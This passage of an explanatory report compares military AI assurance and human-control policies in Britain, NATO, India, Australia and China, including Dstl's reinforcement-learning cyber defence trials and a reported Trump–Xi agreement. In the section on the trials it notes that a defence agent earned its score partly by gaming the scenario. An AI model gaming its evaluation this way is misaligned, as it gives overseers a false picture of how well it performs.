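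Each part of the ministry must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who sends an annual statement, with auditable evidence, on whether the organisation follows the rules. Seventeen organisations had named one by October 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers make sure someone has assessed each system, but they do not test or certify systems themselves. If the laptop tool cut off a headquarters, the officer would have to explain how the organisation approved the tool, and other people would answer for the tests.

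The rules are compulsory, but the ministry described them as an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Teams that cannot comply must understand the risk and plan how they will become compliant. In its 2025 report, the ministry described its work as at a "formative stage", and every organisation said in its statement that a shortage of qualified people was the greatest difficulty. The report covers leadership, training and culture in some detail but does not give the number of systems the organisations approved, delayed or rejected, so readers can't tell whether the rules have ever stopped a system.

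In December 2025, outside advisers on the UK Ministry of Defence's ethics panel, whose views do not bind the ministry, discussed plans for a revised policy. They found the proposals "lacking a focus on the concept of trust" (UK Ministry of Defence, *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes*, 2025). They said that documents from a few years earlier had tried to convince people of AI's potential, but that people now needed to understand what particular products could and could not do. They also asked the ministry to cover AI agents and cyber security risks, and to give people ways to disagree with the machine. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the requirements of JSP 936 and describes practical difficulties in applying them.

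In June 2026 the British defence secretary, John Healey, and the heads of the armed forces and the civil service staff called for speed, as Hegseth had in January. They wrote to everyone in defence that Britain must "adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries". Their letter, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), sets up a task force with four areas of work, none of which is the defence of networks. It does not contain the word "trust". They promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework and, unlike Hegseth, did not create a board to waive the rules.

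They also called for a cultural shift away from "scepticism and occasional use of AI". That would help where staff refuse to try a good tool, but an analyst who is sceptical of a poor one has well-calibrated trust. The letter's most useful promise for assurance is to explore, with the AI Security Institute, ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". If this worked, it would ease the problem of new models arriving every month when testing takes longer. But "any task" is very ambitious, because testing network defence requires realistic attacks on a realistic network, and a general evaluator may have neither.

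### British trials of autonomous cyber defence

Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, has paid for research on AI that responds to a cyber attack once another program has detected it. Its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme was for places that have no cyber specialists, such as a ship at sea or a convoy. One contractor, Frazer-Nash, supplied the AI agents and another, QinetiQ, tested them, according to QinetiQ's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*. This division is sensible because a company that both builds an agent and tests it has a reason to choose easy tests.

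The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, so the agents practised on simulated networks and got points for good results. In one project the agents defended a convoy of self-driving trucks. They earned five points for each truck that arrived on time with its cargo, four if it was late with its cargo, two if it had lost its cargo, and none if it never arrived.

These points determine how readily the agent acts. Suppose a defensive response always makes a truck late, which loses the agent one point, and an unstopped attack always prevents the truck from arriving, which loses it five. The agent should then respond whenever the chance of an attack is above 20%. If the cargo were blood for a field hospital, a late delivery might be nearly as bad as none, so the agent should respond only when it was much surer of an attack. The researchers said their points were still rather abstract and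 planned to refine them with military staff, who are the right people to decide how bad a delay is.

*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer, Foster and colleagues, 2024) reports results from six of the programme's projects. The table shows the clearest of these results and an early result from a related study.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Simple attack in a simulator | The agent did better than a defender following an expert's rules in about half of cases |
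| Simulated control systems of a ship, with agents seeing only 75% of alerts | The agents found winning strategies over 95% of the time |
| Agents moved from one network of nine machines to a different one | They won 93.5% of the time, against 94.4% for agents trained on the second network |
| Agents moved from nine machines to 50 | They won 88.4% of the time |
| Physical test network with sensors, a robot, laptops and servers | The agent blocked a real attack at machine speed, with actions similar to a human defender's |

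The ship result is encouraging because defenders rarely see everything. The agents also divided the work without being told to, with one containing the infection while another removed it. In the first test, the agent coped with an accidental fault in the network's settings that the expert's rules had missed. But the researchers acknowledged that it got its score partly by gaming the scenario, a small early example of the cheating Gray Swan measured in 2026.

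The simulations left out much of what makes network defence hard. Among other things, Miles and colleagues said later work would have to include false alarms, which can outnumber real alerts by 100 to one on a large network. Most of the agents had trained against only a few kinds of attack. The largest network the agents had reliably defended had about 20 machines, and the result for 50 machines was provisional. Even taken at face value, a win rate of 88.4% means losing about one contest in nine, which is a lot if each loss disables a ship's propulsion.

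They concluded that people would have to be involved "to build trust" in such a system for safety-critical defence work. In February 2025, when the programme was in its final year, Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) still gave "Full Auto" cyber defence as the aspiration, but described several products as ready to support human defenders.

Britain has published more about these agents than the US Army has about its own. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Army, because an enemy can learn little about a real network from simulator results. Still, the British researchers reported failures and limits as well as win rates, which makes the successes easier to believe.

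### How NATO members rely on each other

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in July 2024. NATO's *Artificial intelligence* lists six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Apart from lawfulness, these closely follow the American principles. The revision kept them and also addressed frontier models. NATO's summary of the new strategy also named accountability as an issue when people and machines work as a team. NATO released only that summary on the day of the announcement, and it had few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024).

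In October 2022 the allies set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help put the principles into practice. NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) gives "Building Trust" as an aim, including the trust of the public and innovators. Slides from NATO (2024) add "operational end users", the people who will work with the systems. The board is a forum and focal point that can help members agree on methods, but each government still decides what its own forces use.

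Membership of NATO doesn't make one country's approval of military AI valid in another, as British rules show. Before British forces use AI from another country, the senior officer responsible must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and this includes a statement of ethics assurance. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer should check "as far as possible" that the partner will use it in line with that policy. The Ministry of Defence admits that partners may build or use AI in ways incompatible with British rules.

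If each of NATO's 32 members offered one tool to all the others, and every recipient reviewed it from scratch, the alliance would need 32 × 31 = 992 reviews. A common certificate could reduce this to 32 full reviews and some local checks. The board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when Britain issued JSP 936.

A certificate would carry over best between members for facts about a tool's code and training data, as with approvals shared between the US services. Each member would still have to check how the tool behaves on its own network.

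Army Technology's *Nato unveils new AI strategy amid rising security concerns* reports that NATO also wants to make its members' AI systems work together and to counter hostile uses of AI. These two aims can conflict in cyber defence. If members share a detector, one member's discovery can protect the rest, but an attacker who learns to evade the detector can get into all their networks.

NATO and its members use different words for human control. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, American policy calls for appropriate "human judgment", British policy for appropriate "human involvement", and NATO policy for appropriate "judgment and care". A multinational headquarters could satisfy all three with the same procedure if someone decided in advance what "appropriate" meant for each tool.

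### India and Australia

India uses the word "trustworthy" most directly, in the name of its Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework. According to the government's IndiaAI site, the Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the head of India's defence research organisation, Samir Kamat, launched the framework on 17 October 2024. It assesses systems according to risk under five headings, which Vision IAS's *AI and Defence* (2024) lists as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy.

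All five headings are properties of a system or of how it treats people. They do not include human responsibility, which is a separate principle for Britain and NATO. Two official Indian bodies, the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, guide and support the adoption of AI (Gowri, 2025). Such guidance differs from a rule about who must approve a system before use. The law firm JSA considers limited coordination and a "lack of legal enforceability" the main obstacles to putting India's policies into practice, and reports that experts have proposed a regulator for defence AI.

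On cyber security, Chauhan said at the launch that trustworthy systems must be resilient to enemy attack, according to The Pioneer's *CDS launches framework for trustworthy AI in defence* (2024). He was right to treat resilience as part of trustworthiness.

Australia's current policy, the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026), commits the department to a risk-based approach that follows Australian and international law and preserves "individual accountability for AI-enabled decisions and outcomes". The department expects to adjust its controls as the technology changes.

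Individual accountability is hard to apply when several people each control part of a decision. If an agent wrongly isolates a logistics server, one administrator may have set its confidence threshold months earlier, another may have failed to update the list of important machines, and a commander may have approved the agent for a different task. The principle alone doesn't determine which of them should be held accountable for the mistake. Britain's rules address this by requiring responsibility to be clearly assigned for each element of a system, from development to disposal.

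### China's position and its military writers

China's official language emphasises control. In December 2021, the government submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference, calling on countries to make the technology safer, more reliable and more controllable. It said that weapons should always remain under human control and that people should be able to stop them at any time. It also called for AI data to be protected.

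Requiring that people can stop a system is a weaker condition than requiring them to approve what it does. The US Army's planned IRON system has a kill switch, so it could arguably meet the Chinese condition even while isolating machines by itself.

Chinese military writers are more open about whether the technology works. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Many of the writers doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for the battlefield. They worried, much as American testers do, about poor military data, inadequate testing, and networks and sensors that an enemy could attack or deceive.

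These articles give the views of individual officers and researchers, not government policy. Writers who want money for testing have a reason to stress how much is missing, and the articles predate today's AI agents. Still, they are some evidence that China's forces would want more than a successful demonstration before fielding a system, contrary to what Americans who favour fielding AI quickly sometimes seem to assume. Worrying about unreliable AI does not always stop a country from fielding it, as the United States has shown.

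### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. He counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026).

*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two different ways. He said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Under the first, broader description, an agent might need a person's approval every time it isolates a laptop on an army network. Under the second, it could act alone, because isolating a laptop would not count as a major military action.

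The agreement between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI appeared in no written statement released after their talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as reported in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China had said something similar in 2021, so Xi may have conceded nothing new. By late November neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

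Compliance would be difficult to check even with a written agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but an agent that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't by a single setting, which its owner can change in seconds. An outsider who saw a machine disconnect from a Chinese network could not tell whether a person had ordered the disconnection. The agreement might still be useful inside each government, where an official who opposes giving an agent more freedom can now cite the president.

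### What the texts share and where they differ

| | Main term | Conditions | Who is responsible | Cyber security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Justified trust, dependability | Five principles, with compulsory rules on testing and monitoring | Approver set by risk, and a senior officer in each organisation | Analysis of poisoning and misleading inputs; research on autonomous defence |
| NATO | Responsible use | Six principles | Member governments, with a joint review board | Countering hostile uses of AI |
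| India | Trustworthy AI | Five headings for evaluation | A council and an agency that guide adoption | Resilience to enemy attack |
| Australia | Responsible use | Lawfulness and a risk-based approach | Individuals | Separate guidance on AI agents, issued with allies |
| China | Safe, reliable and controllable AI | Human control and the ability to stop a weapon | Governments | Protection of AI data |

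Reliability is the most widely shared idea in these texts, and it implies testing, since nobody can establish that a system is reliable without some kind of test. Human responsibility is nearly as common. Governments that use the same words may still have different requirements. For example, two governments could both require a "reliable" alert filter while one accepts a 10% miss rate and the other accepts only 1%.

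The texts differ more in legal force than in vocabulary. JSP 936 contains compulsory rules for the British ministry, although a team may fall short of them while it works towards compliance. The effect of NATO's principles depends on how each member applies them, and China's paper sets out what countries ought to do. A short principle can outlast several generations of models, which helps when the technology changes every few months. But an official under pressure can more easily claim to have followed a principle than a rule that requires a separate team to test the system.

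Britain is also the clearest about named officers. An ally with a question about a British tool can find out which organisation's senior officer to ask, and that officer must sign a statement every year. Naming an officer does not guarantee that the tool works, particularly as the post carries no duty to test it, but it makes it harder for everyone involved to assume that somebody else has checked.

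None of this has produced much openness about results. Britain has published win rates from its research, but its annual report on responsible AI contains no error rates for systems in use. The second part of JSP 936, which includes the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not generally available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for the ministry's AI teams. Some secrecy is justified, but before connecting its network to Britain's, a NATO member with the right clearances could reasonably ask for the false-alarm and miss rates of the tools that defend Britain's network, and for the date and version of the last test.
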